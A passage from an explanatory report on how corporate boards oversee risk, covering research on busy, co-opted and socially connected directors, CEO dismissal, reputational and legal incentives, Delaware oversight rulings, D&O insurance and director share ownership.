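Directors who sit on many boards have even less time to learn about each company. In *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, Fich and Shivdasani (2004) studied 508 large industrial companies from 1989 to 1995 and counted directors as busy if they sat on three or more boards. About half of all the outside directors were busy. At 21% of the companies, at least half of the outside directors were busy, and those companies were less profitable and had lower market values relative to their book values. They were also no more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results than companies with boards dominated by insiders.

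The study opens with Elaine Chao, who left six corporate boards when she became US labor secretary in 2001. Those companies' shares rose by an average of 3.8% around the news of her nomination. The paper acknowledges that investors may simply have liked having a former director in the cabinet. It has broader and better evidence that share prices tended to fall at a director's existing companies when he or she became busy by joining another board. The only change at those companies was how much of the director's time they could expect.

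Ferris and colleagues (2003) had found no relation between company value and the average number of board seats that directors held. Fich and Shivdasani reply that an average doesn't show whether most of the board is overstretched, and that the earlier study did not follow companies over time. Their finding also fits the evidence that companies do worse while independent directors are distracted. But a director with several seats probably has experience and a reputation that other companies want, so a strict limit could exclude some of the best candidates.

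Committee work takes time too. *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009) studied S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2006 where most independent directors sat on at least two of the audit, pay and nominating committees. These boards were better at monitoring. They were quicker to replace chief executives after poor results, gave them less pay beyond what the job explained, and allowed less manipulation of profits.

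The same companies made worse acquisitions. Investors' reaction to the deals was 1.5 percentage points less favorable. Company value was also lower, by about 2 points at simple companies and 12 points at complex ones, where the board's advice presumably matters more. Faleye and colleagues conclude that directors who spend more hours on compliance have fewer left for strategy. In a survey they cite, 84% of directors said this had happened to them at least to some extent.

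Preventing a disaster might be worth losing an acquisition, but the three committees deal with accounts, salaries and board seats, so the extra monitoring may not cover the most serious risks. A director who sits on all three could be an excellent monitor by this study's measures without ever reading a safety report.

### Whether directors understand what they hear

Gold mining is convenient for studying expertise because every company faces the same obvious risk, a fall in the price of gold. A company can hedge against it, for example by agreeing today on a price for part of next year's output. Dionne, Maalaoui Chun and Triki (2019), in *The governance of risk management*, combined detailed hedging records from North American gold mining companies with information on their directors' education and careers. The data come from the 1990s, when the law placed few restrictions on who could sit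 on a board.

Directors' financial knowledge raised company value through hedging, and the effect was stronger when the directors were also independent. After sudden changes in the gold price, companies with financially educated directors hedged more effectively than the average company. In a 2015 version of the study, Dionne and colleagues also scored each company on whether it would have met the Sarbanes-Oxley rules of 2002 and the NYSE rules of 2003. Meeting the Sarbanes-Oxley rules affected hedging, but meeting the NYSE rules generally did not. Meeting either set of rules had little effect on company value.

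The published version adds that companies that hedge more also attract highly educated directors, so cause and effect may run both ways. Researchers disagree about whether hedging raises company value.

Accounting research gives some support to the idea that independent directors need relevant knowledge to be useful. According to Dionne and colleagues, Agrawal and Chadha (2005) found that companies were less likely to have to correct their published accounts if an independent director had a background in accounting or finance, but found no such link for independence alone. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) found less manipulation of profits where the audit committee included independent directors with experience in the company's industry.

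Duchin and colleagues, however, found that directors' financial expertise had no significant effect on company performance. The two sets of results are compatible if expertise helps with the problem a director knows about but does little for the company as a whole. If so, an accountant on the board should make the accounts more reliable, and a company worried about its chemical plant should look for a director who understands chemical plants. The point about chemical plants is an extrapolation, since these studies all concern financial knowledge or financial results.

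### Ways to narrow the gap

Adams and Ferreira suggest separating advice from monitoring, as some European countries do with a management board and a supervisory board. Chief executives can then ask one board for advice without giving the other information to use against them. American companies do something similar when they leave monitoring to committees of outsiders. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2015) found that committees' share of board activity rose from 36% before Sarbanes-Oxley to 47% after it, so boards did more of their work without insiders present. The change did not appear to make companies more valuable. This is discouraging, but it doesn't directly test the separation of advice from monitoring, because the same people still sit on the committees and the full board.

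A direct reporting line gives the board a second source of information. In the example of the dangerous product, suppose an inspector reports straight to the board and catches half of the dangers that the executives conceal. If neither the executives nor the inspector report a danger, the board should put the chance that the product is dangerous at 25 in 925, or just under 3%, compared with 5% without the inspector. If the inspector reports to the executives and they can suppress the findings, the chance stays at 5%.

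Armstrong and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for such reporting lines. The information gap between traders narrowed more at companies that also had to make their audit committee, which meets the internal auditors without management, more independent. Banks whose chief risk officer reports to the board provide a closer test. Companies could also give a second executive a board seat. In a model by Raheja (2005), which Harris and Raviv summarize, insiders reveal what they know because it improves their chances of becoming the next chief executive. Most large American companies have moved away from having a second executive on the board.

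The argument for giving directors their own staff is mostly theoretical. Nine outside directors who each spend five days a year on the company put in 45 days between them, while one full-time analyst works about five times as long. The model by Baldenius, Meng and Qiu predicts that boards should be less friendly when information is easy for them to gather, because they then depend less on the chief executive's goodwill. Staff would only help if they had access to the company's records and did not need the chief executive's approval for promotion.

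Outside auditors already check the accounts of every listed company. Armstrong and colleagues found that audit fees rose somewhat more at companies that had to make both the board and the audit committee more independent, which suggests that independent directors pay for more checking when they can. Higher fees don't prove that the auditors found more. Financial auditors don't inspect equipment, so a board that wants the same protection against explosions has to hire an engineer and make sure the report reaches the directors before management can edit it.

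## Who chooses independent directors and when they act against management

Directors can pass every test of independence and still owe their seats to the chief executive. At most listed companies, a committee of independent directors now nominates candidates, but the chief executive can suggest names and object to others. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, point out that chief executives at least approve the list of candidates. Directors who want to keep their seats and pay have to be on that list again at the next election.

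Even without any threat from the chief executive, a director may hold back out of gratitude for the appointment, or because it is unpleasant to question an old friend's competence in front of others. Long service can have a similar effect. Nell Minow, a governance analyst quoted by Coles and colleagues, thinks it is human nature that directors find it harder to push a chief executive for answers the longer they have been on the board.

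### How success buys influence over the board

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, ask how a board that the chief executive helps to choose can monitor him effectively. In their model, the board learns something about his ability from the company's early results, then bargains with him over his pay and who will fill vacant seats. Afterwards, the board decides whether to make the effort to investigate him further, and it may dismiss him because of what it learns. Independent directors are more willing to make that effort, so he wants fewer of them.

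A hypothetical example illustrates where the chief executive's bargaining power comes from. Suppose a typical replacement would be worth $100 million to the company. After mediocre results, the current chief executive is equally likely to be worth $80 million or $130 million, an average of $105 million. If the board keeps him without investigating, it expects that $105 million. If it investigates, it can replace him when he is worth only $80 million, which raises the expected value to $115 million. Friendly directors who don't investigate therefore cost the company $10 million on average.

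After excellent results, the CEO is instead equally likely to be worth $110 million or $160 million to the company. Investigating him is pointless because the board would keep him either way, and losing him would cost the company $35 million on average. The board therefore has good reason to agree if he asks for friendlier directors.

The bargaining model predicts that companies add independent directors after poor results and that boards become less independent the longer a chief executive stays. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) reports strong evidence for both predictions. *CEO-Board Dynamics* uses much longer records, from 1920 to 2011, and also finds that board independence rises when a new chief executive takes over and then declines, faster after good results. But the effect of a chief executive's time in office is small,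 so bargaining probably explains only part of how boards change.

The bargain works for the owners as long as good results come from ability, but good results can also come from hidden risk. A chief executive who skips maintenance at a chemical plant will report higher profits until there is an accident. If those profits help him get friendlier directors, the board could become less willing to investigate as the danger grows.

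### When the chief executive helps to choose

In the 1990s, many chief executives still sat on their company's nominating committee. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, found that companies appointed fewer independent directors, and more outsiders with conflicts of interest, when the chief executive sat on the committee or the company had none. When these companies did appoint an independent director, their share prices reacted significantly less favorably than those of other companies making such appointments. The study covers 1994 to 1996. The 2003 exchange rules have since taken chief executives off the committee at most listed companies.

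Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their top executives, partly by appointing them. This did not happen where the chief executive gained more social ties to independent directors, which suggests that chief executives seek allies among their executives when they have fewer on the board. These connections could matter for risk oversight, because top executives are often best placed to warn the board about the chief executive's mistakes.

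### Friends on the board

The exchange rules do not consider whether a director is friends with the chief executive. *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) found that 87% of the boards studied were independent by the conventional definition, but only 62% were also independent when social ties to the chief executive disqualified a director. Boards that met the stricter standard paid the chief executive less, and both the chief executive's pay and chances of keeping the job depended more on results.

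Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, used the biographies of 20,189 directors at S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2007 to identify those connected to the chief executive through another board, a past employer, a school, or a club or charity. Companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to add connected directors. Fracassi and Tate found no significant relation between board independence and company value until they counted connected directors as insiders. Greater independence was then associated with higher value, which may help to explain why so many studies find that independence makes no difference on average.

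Fracassi and Tate also used directors' deaths and retirements as a natural experiment. Company value rose after a connected director died or retired, and the change differed significantly from the change after an unconnected director did. Companies with more connected directors also made more acquisitions. Their bids cost shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids. Most of the damage occurred at companies where shareholders had few rights. Retirements are weaker evidence than deaths because a director may time a retirement to suit the company, but this would bias the comparison only if connected directors timed theirs differently from others.

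The reforms that followed Sarbanes-Oxley did not noticeably reduce the share of connected directors, and Delaware's June 2026 ruling on directors' ties probably will not either.

Ties through a mutual friend are even harder to see. Balsam, Kwack and Lee (2017), in *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover*, found that chief executives earned more if they had a friend in common with an independent director, but not if the director was a direct friend. The researchers suggest that directors with visible ties fear provoking outrage. Chief executives with either kind of tie were less likely to be forced out. IEDP's *Corporate Governance and the Old Boys' Network* reports research by Nguyen in which connected chief executives were almost three times less likely to be fired for the same poor performance.

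### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Coles and colleagues classify directors by when they joined the board rather than by their friendships. They call a director co-opted if he or she joined after the current chief executive took office. At S&P 1500 companies between 1996 and 2010, an average of 69% of directors were independent and 47% were co-opted. Only about a third were independent and had joined the board before the chief executive took office.

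The usual measure of independence, the share of directors who are independent, doesn't show how many of them joined under the current chief executive. Suppose a new chief executive joins a company with ten directors, seven of them independent, and each year one of the original seven is replaced by another independent director. After five years the board is still 70% independent, but five of the seven joined under the current chief executive. In the real data, too, independence stayed at around 69% over a chief executive's time in office, while co-option, the share of directors appointed during that time, rose.

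Co-opted directors are those who joined the board after the chief executive took office. If their share of the board rose by one standard deviation, or about three seats on a board of ten, the link between poor share performance and the chief executive's dismissal weakened by about two-thirds. The chief executive's pay was also 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year, and the company invested 3% more. Co-opted directors were weak monitors even if they counted as independent. Independent directors who joined before the chief executive were associated with lower pay and a stronger link between results and dismissal. Most of them had hired the chief executive, but they don't seem to have been reluctant to admit a mistake.

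Long-serving chief executives have more co-opted directors but also more power in general, which could explain the results. The results held, however, after Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that length of service could explain. They also used the exchange rules as a natural experiment, since the rules made companies without an independent majority add directors, who were co-opted by definition. In this test, the effect on pay remained clear, the effect on dismissal had weaker statistical support, and the effect on investment was no longer significant.

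Appointment date is also a crude measure of loyalty, since a director forced onto the board by a hostile investor counts as co-opted. But the results fit the evidence from directors' sudden deaths, to which investors reacted more favorably if the current chief executive had appointed the director.

### The case for familiarity

A board's friendship with the chief executive may still do more good than harm. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells a friendly board more. Westphal (1999) surveyed chief executives and outside directors and found that social ties were associated with more frequent advice, and more frequent advice with better performance. According to *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness* (2022), later research finds that ties to the chief executive improve a board's advice but impair its monitoring. In takeovers, for example,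 social ties are associated with better returns for the buyer when advice matters most and worse returns when monitoring matters most.

Fracassi and Tate's results suggest that a board friendly with management does more harm than good at the average large company. The net effect on risk oversight is less clear, because such a board may hear more warnings but act on fewer of them.

### Pay and dismissal, but seldom risk

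Most of this research measures things that are easy to find in public records, such as pay and departures.

| Study | What it measured | Nearest it came to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shivdasani and Yermack | Who joined the board, share price reactions | Not measured |
| Hwang and Kim | Pay, replacement of the chief executive | Not measured |
| Fracassi and Tate | Company value, acquisitions | Losses on acquisitions |
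| Coles and colleagues | Dismissal, pay, investment | Spending on plant and equipment |
| Balsam and colleagues | Pay, forced departures | Not measured |

Bad acquisitions and heavy spending can make a company riskier, but they are not measures of risk. A chief executive with a friendly board may not take more risk, since executives can be more cautious than shareholders would like. In a survey for the ECGI, a European corporate governance research institute, Masulis reports that when state laws made hostile takeovers harder, executives had less to fear from the market and made more acquisitions that reduced risk but were less profitable. A friendly board could have the same effect. But this caution applies to risks to the chief executive's own job or fortune, and chief executives have less reason to be careful about harm that falls mainly on other people.

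In *The Contributions of the Role of Independent Directors* (2026), Nisab argues that boards full of independent directors failed at Wells Fargo and Boeing, among others, partly because executives influence who joins. At Enron, 14 of the 15 directors counted as independent. These cases show that formal independence isn't enough to prevent disasters, but because they are all failures, they can't show how often similar boards prevented one.

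### When boards dismiss the chief executive

Boards seldom use their strongest power, which is to dismiss the CEO. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) reports that 2.9% of CEOs are dismissed for poor performance each year. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) reviews earlier studies in which CEOs at the worst-performing tenth of companies were only 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to be forced out in a given year than those at the best-performing tenth.

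These figures probably understate how much boards react, because companies often present a dismissal as a retirement. Jenter and Lewellen found that the rate of supposedly voluntary departures was 13.7% a year at the very worst performers and 6.8% at the very best. They estimate that 38% to 55% of all departures would not have happened if results had been good.

Weisbach (1988) found that CEO departures depended more on company performance where outsiders held over 60% of board seats than where they held under 40%. In *Board Structure and Monitoring*, Guo and Masulis (2013) tested whether independence was the cause by using the 2003 stock exchange rules, which forced some companies to change their boards. In a sample of 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009, they matched these companies with similar ones in the same industry that already complied.

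Before the rules, when a company without an independent majority on its board fell from the 75th to the 25th percentile of share performance, the chance that its chief executive would be forced out rose by 1.5 percentage points. Requiring an independent majority added 2.4 points to that increase. Requiring a fully independent nominating committee added 2 points, even at companies that already had an independent majority, and the effect was stronger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Independent audit and pay committees made no significant difference.

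These results seem to conflict with those of Coles and colleagues, since many of the new directors must have joined under a sitting chief executive. One explanation is that co-opted outsiders are tougher monitors than insiders, but weaker ones than outsiders who joined before the chief executive took office. Another is that directors feel less loyalty to the chief executive if an independent committee chose them. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because 95% of the companies without an independent majority also lacked an independent nominating committee. Either way, the results are fairly good evidence that who chooses directors affects what boards later do.

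### Why dismissal is a blunt tool against risk

Boards judge chief executives mostly by recent results, which are poor evidence of the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Jenter and Lewellen found that chief executives' departures depended on performance over the last three to four years, not on earlier results. Suppose a chief executive saves money by skipping maintenance, which creates a 2% chance of an explosion each year. There is a 92% chance that nothing explodes in four years, and without an explosion, the company's profits look better than they would under a careful chief executive.

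Boards also seem to confuse luck with performance. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 1,590 chief executive departures from 1993 to 2001. When the industry component of a company's performance fell from the 75th to the 25th percentile, the chance of a forced departure rose by about 50%, although the chief executive presumably had no control over the industry. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article reports that boards were about half as likely to dismiss a chief executive when the year's shareholder return was just above zero as when it was just below. Such a small difference in returns reveals almost nothing about ability. Boards that misjudge such simple evidence will probably struggle to judge risks that don't show up in the share price.

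Dismissal is also all or nothing, and a new chief executive won't necessarily fix a specific hazard such as a sticking pressure valve. The board could instead order an inspection, refuse to approve an expansion or cut a bonus. Removing the chief executive over a danger that others can't yet see is hard to defend to employees and investors, and they may force the board to reinstate him, as they did after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

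Boards act more readily once trouble is public. Jenter and Lewellen found large increases in performance-related departures of chief executives around cases of corporate misconduct. But directors' personal interests can still discourage them from acting. Beneish, Marshall and Yang (2016) studied companies that had misreported their accounts. When it was unclear whether keeping or replacing the chief executive would cost more, outside directors were more likely to keep him if they and he had both profited from selling shares during the misreporting.

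Directors who see trouble coming can also leave rather than confront management. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), in *The dark side of outside directors*, found that after a director's surprise departure, companies performed worse and were more likely to have to correct their accounts. They were also more likely to suffer an extreme fall in their share price, which makes this one of the few studies of directors' behavior to look at tail risk. Some directors had probably seen the trouble coming and left to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work, so the departures are unlikely to have caused all of these problems.

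## Reputation, lawsuits and future careers as motives for directors

Directors who quit before trouble becomes public are often protecting their reputations. Fama and Jensen argued in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) that the same concern could also lead directors to monitor well enough to prevent such trouble. Most outside directors at the time had their main job at another large organization, and their value to employers depended on how well they seemed to do that job. A board seat let them show they were expert at checking other people's decisions. If the company's controls failed and a hostile bidder had to step in, they could lose far more than their small fees.

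How reputation affects a director's oversight depends on whose good opinion the director wants. Fama and Jensen expect executives to nominate the outside directors at a company whose controls work well. They also write that a board seat shows a director can work within a system of shared control. If a director insists on an investigation that finds nothing, shareholders may consider the director careful, but chief executives may consider the director difficult. If chief executives influence the next nomination, a director who wants more board seats has a reason not to press for an investigation.

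### Lost seats after accounting failures

Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, followed outside directors at 409 companies that corrected their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. At 264 of these companies, the correction lowered profits. Within three years, 48% of their outside directors had left the board, compared with 33% at similar companies with comparable performance that made no correction. The directors also lost 25% of their seats on other boards. Departures and lost seats were both more common among audit committee members and after more serious corrections.

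Some of these directors probably left by choice, a possibility Srinivasan could not rule out, so the figures may overstate the penalty. Audit committee members who uncover a fraud may lose as many seats as those who miss one, which gives directors a reason to hope that a problem stays hidden until they have left.

*Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2007) studied what happened to outside directors after their company was sued for fraud. They did not leave that company's board at an unusual rate, but they lost a significant number of seats on other boards. They were more likely to lose seats at companies with stronger governance, and the value of those companies rose when the directors left. This suggests that well-governed companies are more likely than others to avoid directors with a record of poor monitoring.

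Other evidence is mixed. Srinivasan cites Coles and Hoi (2003), who found that directors were three times as likely to gain seats on other boards if their company had not adopted protection against takeovers. Chief executives usually welcome such protection, so these directors seem to have benefited from siding with shareholders. But according to a summary by Masulis and Mobbs, *Reputation Penalties* by Ertimur, Ferri and Maber (2012) found only weak evidence that the market punishes directors of companies that falsely dated their executives' share options.

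### Where directors put their effort

*Independent director incentives* (Masulis and Mobbs, 2013), an early version of a 2014 article, tests whether directors work harder at companies that can do more for their reputation. It covers independent directors who sat on several S&P 1500 boards from 1997 to 2006, and ranks each director's companies by market value. Directors were less likely to miss meetings at their larger companies, and attendance improved when a company moved up a director's ranking. One director attended at least 75% of the meetings every year at the brewer Anheuser-Busch, his largest company, but missed more than a quarter in each of two years at Affymetrix, a smaller one.

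When results worsened, directors gave up their less prestigious seats more readily than their prestigious ones. Companies where more of the directors held one of their more prestigious seats dismissed chief executives less often overall, but poor results increased the chance of dismissal more at these companies. Attendance is a weak measure of effort, since only 2% of independent directors missed more than a quarter of meetings. Still, the results suggest that directors care about their reputations and that small companies benefit less from this. This is worrying for risk oversight, because a small chemical company can have a very dangerous plant.

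Better evidence on speaking up comes from China, where listed companies must disclose independent directors' objections. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) used voting records from 2004 to 2012 to compare directors voting on the same proposal. Directors more concerned about their careers were more likely to dissent, and dissenters later gained more board seats and faced a lower risk of regulatory sanctions.

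These results support Fama and Jensen, but disclosure probably matters a great deal. American boards rarely publish split votes, so a director who objects may annoy the chief executive without getting public credit.

### The duty of oversight

Directors may also monitor because they fear a lawsuit. In Delaware, the duty of oversight comes from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a health care company that had paid heavy penalties over illegal payments to doctors. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that directors may be liable if they fail to set up a reasonable system for reporting problems, or set one up and then consciously ignore it or the warnings it produces. In both cases the directors must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knowingly neglected their job and weren't just careless.

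Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people it harmed. The board normally decides whether the company sues. To sue without the board's approval, a shareholder has to show at the outset that most directors cannot judge the matter fairly, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. For more than twenty years, few oversight suits got past this stage.

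*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier for shareholders to pursue claims against directors for failing to oversee risk. In 2015, listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to continue because the complaint described a board with no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no procedure for sending managers' safety reports to the board. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board's minutes did not mention them. Food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream, so the court expected the board to make some effort to monitor it. By the same reasoning, the board of a chemical company should have some way of hearing about a faulty valve.

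The Blue Bell case was the first oversight suit to reach trial, and the hearings ended in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), the directors' testimony raised doubts about the company's reporting system, but a ruling for the directors was still very likely.

Other recent rulings have been mixed. In a case involving Teligent, a bankrupt drug company, the court dismissed claims that directors had ignored warnings but allowed the claim that they had no adequate reporting system (Sidley, 2026). Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a ruling that some directors of eXp World Holdings must answer claims that they ignored clear signs of sexual misconduct.

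In August 2026, however, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors over a panel that blew out of an aircraft in flight. The court found that the board had robust reporting systems and had exercised business judgment, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). Yim, Cohen and Weiden think the ruling may further reduce directors' exposure to liability (*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, 2026).

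These rulings give directors a strong reason to set up a reporting system and keep minutes that show they used it. They give directors less reason to make sure the system works, because directors do not breach their duty by responding poorly in good faith. The duty mostly concerns whether the company itself obeys the law. Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, describes a 2026 ruling that shareholders cannot use the duty to challenge failed investments in hindsight or to blame directors for missing misconduct by third parties. Directors will therefore rarely be liable for a dangerous activity that no law forbids.

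The 2025 amendments to Delaware's statute left the duty of oversight in place but limited the records that shareholders can inspect before suing, mainly to formal documents such as board minutes. This makes it harder to show that directors ignored a warning that reached them informally. Delaware also has a commercial reason not to make liability stricter. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states are trying to attract companies by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors.

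### Who pays when directors lose

Directors seldom pay even when a suit succeeds. If they were merely careless, an exculpation clause in the company's charter will usually protect them from paying damages. Delaware has allowed these clauses since 1986. They don't cover bad faith, so they don't protect directors who breach the duty of oversight.

The second protection is indemnification, in which the company pays on the directors' behalf. Delaware allows this for directors who acted in good faith. But when shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company cannot cover the damages, because it would be paying itself.

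Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance can pay in that situation and when the company is bankrupt. Some companies buy an extra policy for their directors alone, so that claims against executives cannot use up the money. Insurers can refuse to pay for deliberate misconduct, but most cases settle without anyone admitting to it. The Blue Bell case is unusual partly because it went to trial without insurance cover. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that many other companies' insurers have paid to settle oversight claims.

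*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) tried to find every case since 1980 in which outside directors of a listed US company had paid damages or legal costs themselves. Public records seldom show who paid, so the researchers interviewed lawyers at 91 firms, as well as insurers, brokers and officials. They found 13 cases through the end of 2005, while shareholders filed 3,239 federal securities suits between 1991 and 2004 alone. Directors paid after a trial in only one of the 13 cases.

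Ten of the cases involved oversight failures, and in nine of them the company was insolvent. Usually its insurance was also missing, small or in dispute. The best-known payments came after the frauds at WorldCom, where twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million, and Enron, where ten paid $13 million to settle the main shareholder suit. In both cases, the investors leading the suit insisted that directors contribute their own money.

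Black and colleagues conclude that a director with good insurance risks having to pay personally only in a "perfect storm", when the company is insolvent, the damages exceed the insurance, and investors have a strong claim under securities law. Usually the people most to blame must also be rich enough to be worth pursuing. Otherwise, a lawsuit mainly harms a director by taking up time, causing aggravation and damaging their reputation.

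Later data suggest that payments were somewhat more common than this for a few years. In *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions*, Klausner, Hegland and Goforth (2013) found that outside directors paid in 13 of 660 settlements (2%) of class actions filed from 2000 to 2005. The earlier study found the same number of cases over 25 years, but it probably ended before some of these suits settled, and it may have missed others. Klausner and colleagues found no payments by outside directors in 253 settlements of cases filed from 2006 to 2010, though 18% of the cases from that period were still open.

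Large claims against directors still occur. Settlements for former directors of Peregrine Systems, a software company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, came to $61.55 million, according to The D&O Diary's *Court Approves Outside Directors Massive Settlement in Peregrine Systems Securities Suit* (2009). According to the article, the case is a reminder that directors' own assets can be at risk, though personal payments are relatively rare.

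### When a court made directors pay

A Chinese judgment in November 2021 suddenly made personal liability look real for independent directors. A court in Guangzhou ordered Kangmei Pharmaceutical, which had published false accounts, to pay investors about 2.46 billion yuan. The court made five independent directors jointly liable for part of this, three of them for up to 10% and two for up to 5%. Even 5% was about 123 million yuan, more than a thousand years of fees for a director earning 100,000 yuan a year.

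Dozens of independent directors at other listed companies resigned in the following weeks. The judgment can serve as a natural experiment, but it is much harder to show that the directors who stayed monitored more than that others left. The judgment alarmed directors at every listed company, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. In 2023, China's securities regulator also began requiring independent directors to spend at least 15 days a year working on site at each company, which makes it hard to attribute later improvements to the judgment alone.

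The resignations fit a warning from Black and colleagues that too much fear of liability can drive away qualified directors and make the rest too cautious. A director who resigns avoids future liability, but the company still has the same problem and one fewer person to deal with it. If directors leave the riskiest companies first, stricter liability could weaken oversight where shareholders need it most. A smaller but more certain penalty, such as losing one year's fees without insurance cover, might encourage more monitoring while giving directors less reason to resign.

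### Comparing the fee with the risks

A hypothetical director earns $300,000 a year from each of three companies, a little less than the S&P 500 average, and expects to keep each seat for five more years, so each seat is worth $1.5 million. At one of the companies, there is a 4% chance each year that shareholders file a securities suit. Half of such suits settle, and in 2% of settlements the director personally pays $1 million, so the director's chance of paying in any year is 0.04%.

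The company also has a 2% chance each year of a serious accounting failure. Going by Srinivasan's figures, a failure would cost the director a quarter of the two other seats on average, or $750,000. The chance of losing the seat at the company itself would rise by 15 percentage points, an average loss of another $225,000.

| Possible loss | Cost if it happens | Chance each year | Expected cost a year |
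|---|---|---|---|
| Personal payment in a settlement | $1,000,000 | 0.04% | $400 |
| Seats on other boards | $750,000 | 2% | $15,000 |
| Greater risk of losing this seat | $225,000 | 2% | $4,500 |

The total is $19,900 a year, or about 7% of the fee, and almost all of it comes from lost seats. These assumptions probably overstate the cost of lost seats, since directors give up some seats anyway. They also leave out the time and worry that a lawsuit brings.

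Suppose the director could halve all these risks by pressing the chief executive much harder. This would save the director $9,950 a year, but it would cost $15,000 if it raised the chance of losing the seat by just one percentage point. A director who cared only about money would stay quiet, even though the market does punish poor monitoring. Many directors would speak up anyway, but out of conscience or professional pride rather than fear of punishment.

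### Harm that is rare, late or very large

These penalties are even weaker for dangers that rarely cause harm. If the chance of a disaster is 0.1% a year instead of 2%, the expected cost of the lost seats falls from $19,500 to $975 a year. A director who ignores the danger will almost certainly leave the board before it causes harm, while a colleague who repeatedly asks for expensive precautions may gain only a reputation for being difficult.

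The penalties are also weaker when harm takes years to appear. The average independent director in Masulis and Mobbs's data was 60 years old and had served on the board for almost eight years. If a chemical leak takes fifteen years to make people ill, this director will be 75 by then and may have no board seats left to lose. It may also be hard to work out which directors should have acted. Lawsuits become harder too, because memories fade, records disappear and the law limits how long people can wait to sue.

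Directors are most likely to pay with their own money when a very large disaster bankrupts the company and exhausts its insurance. But they can't lose more than they have, so beyond a certain point the threat stops growing with the harm. A director with $5 million risks the same $5 million whether an explosion does $50 million of damage or $50 billion. A disaster that also wrecked the courts or the wider economy might leave a careless director no worse off than a careful one, because the market for directors, which could otherwise penalize carelessness, would no longer function.

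## Directors and trustees who own no shares

The risk of being sued or losing their seats gives directors only a weak reason to prevent a disaster. Owning shares gives them a stronger reason to pay attention, but it also inclines them to share the owners' view of which risks are worth taking. Directors with no financial stake don't have this bias, though they may have less reason to work hard.

Suppose a chemical company is worth $2 billion and one of its directors owns 0.1% of it, or $2 million in shares. If the director gives up a few weekends and uncovers $20 million of waste, those shares gain about $20,000. Now suppose the board considers a $10 million safety upgrade that would prevent an average of $30 million of damage to the neighborhood. Without the upgrade, the company would have to pay for only $4 million of that damage. The upgrade would therefore leave the neighbors $26 million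 better off but lose the shareholders $6 million, including $6,000 of the director's money. A director without shares would have no money at stake in either case.

### Larger stakes and higher profits

*Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2013) compared five measures of governance at US companies from 1998 to 2007. Companies with more independent boards had lower operating profits before 2002 and higher ones afterwards. The reversal may be due more to which companies added independent directors than to the directors' effect on profits. Before the 2002 reforms, troubled companies had the most reason to add outsiders, but the reforms then pushed healthy companies to add them too.

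The results for share ownership were more consistent. In *Corporate governance and firm performance*, Bhagat and Bolton (2019) extended the data to 2016, with almost 15,000 annual observations of S&P 1500 companies. They measured the dollar value of the shares held by the median director, who might have the deciding vote on a split board. Companies whose median director held more stock had higher profits over the next two years.

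| Companies, by the median director's holding | Average holding | Return on assets compared with the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | $218,779 | 0.87 points lower |
| Second quarter | $812,515 | 0.35 points lower |
| Third quarter | $2,029,804 | 0.41 points higher |
| Highest quarter | $5,348,599 | 0.86 points higher |

One problem is that the value of a holding depends on the share price. A director's 10,000 shares are worth $200,000 at $20 each and $1 million at $100 each. Investors pay more for shares when they expect high profits, so valuable holdings would predict high profits even if the directors did nothing.

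Bhagat and Bolton tried to rule out a related explanation, that insiders keep or buy shares because they know good results are coming. They looked only at companies whose chief executive had not traded any shares for two years, and the link remained. This test addresses private information but not the effect of the share price. In their main statistical method, they also tried to isolate the effect of ownership by predicting ownership from the proportion of directors who are currently chief executives. That works only if having chief executives on the board affects profits solely through ownership, which is hard to believe.

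The study also can't show much about directors who own no shares, because only about 4% of directors at these companies owned none. Even in the quarter with the smallest holdings, the typical director had more than $200,000 invested.

### Shares, options and risk

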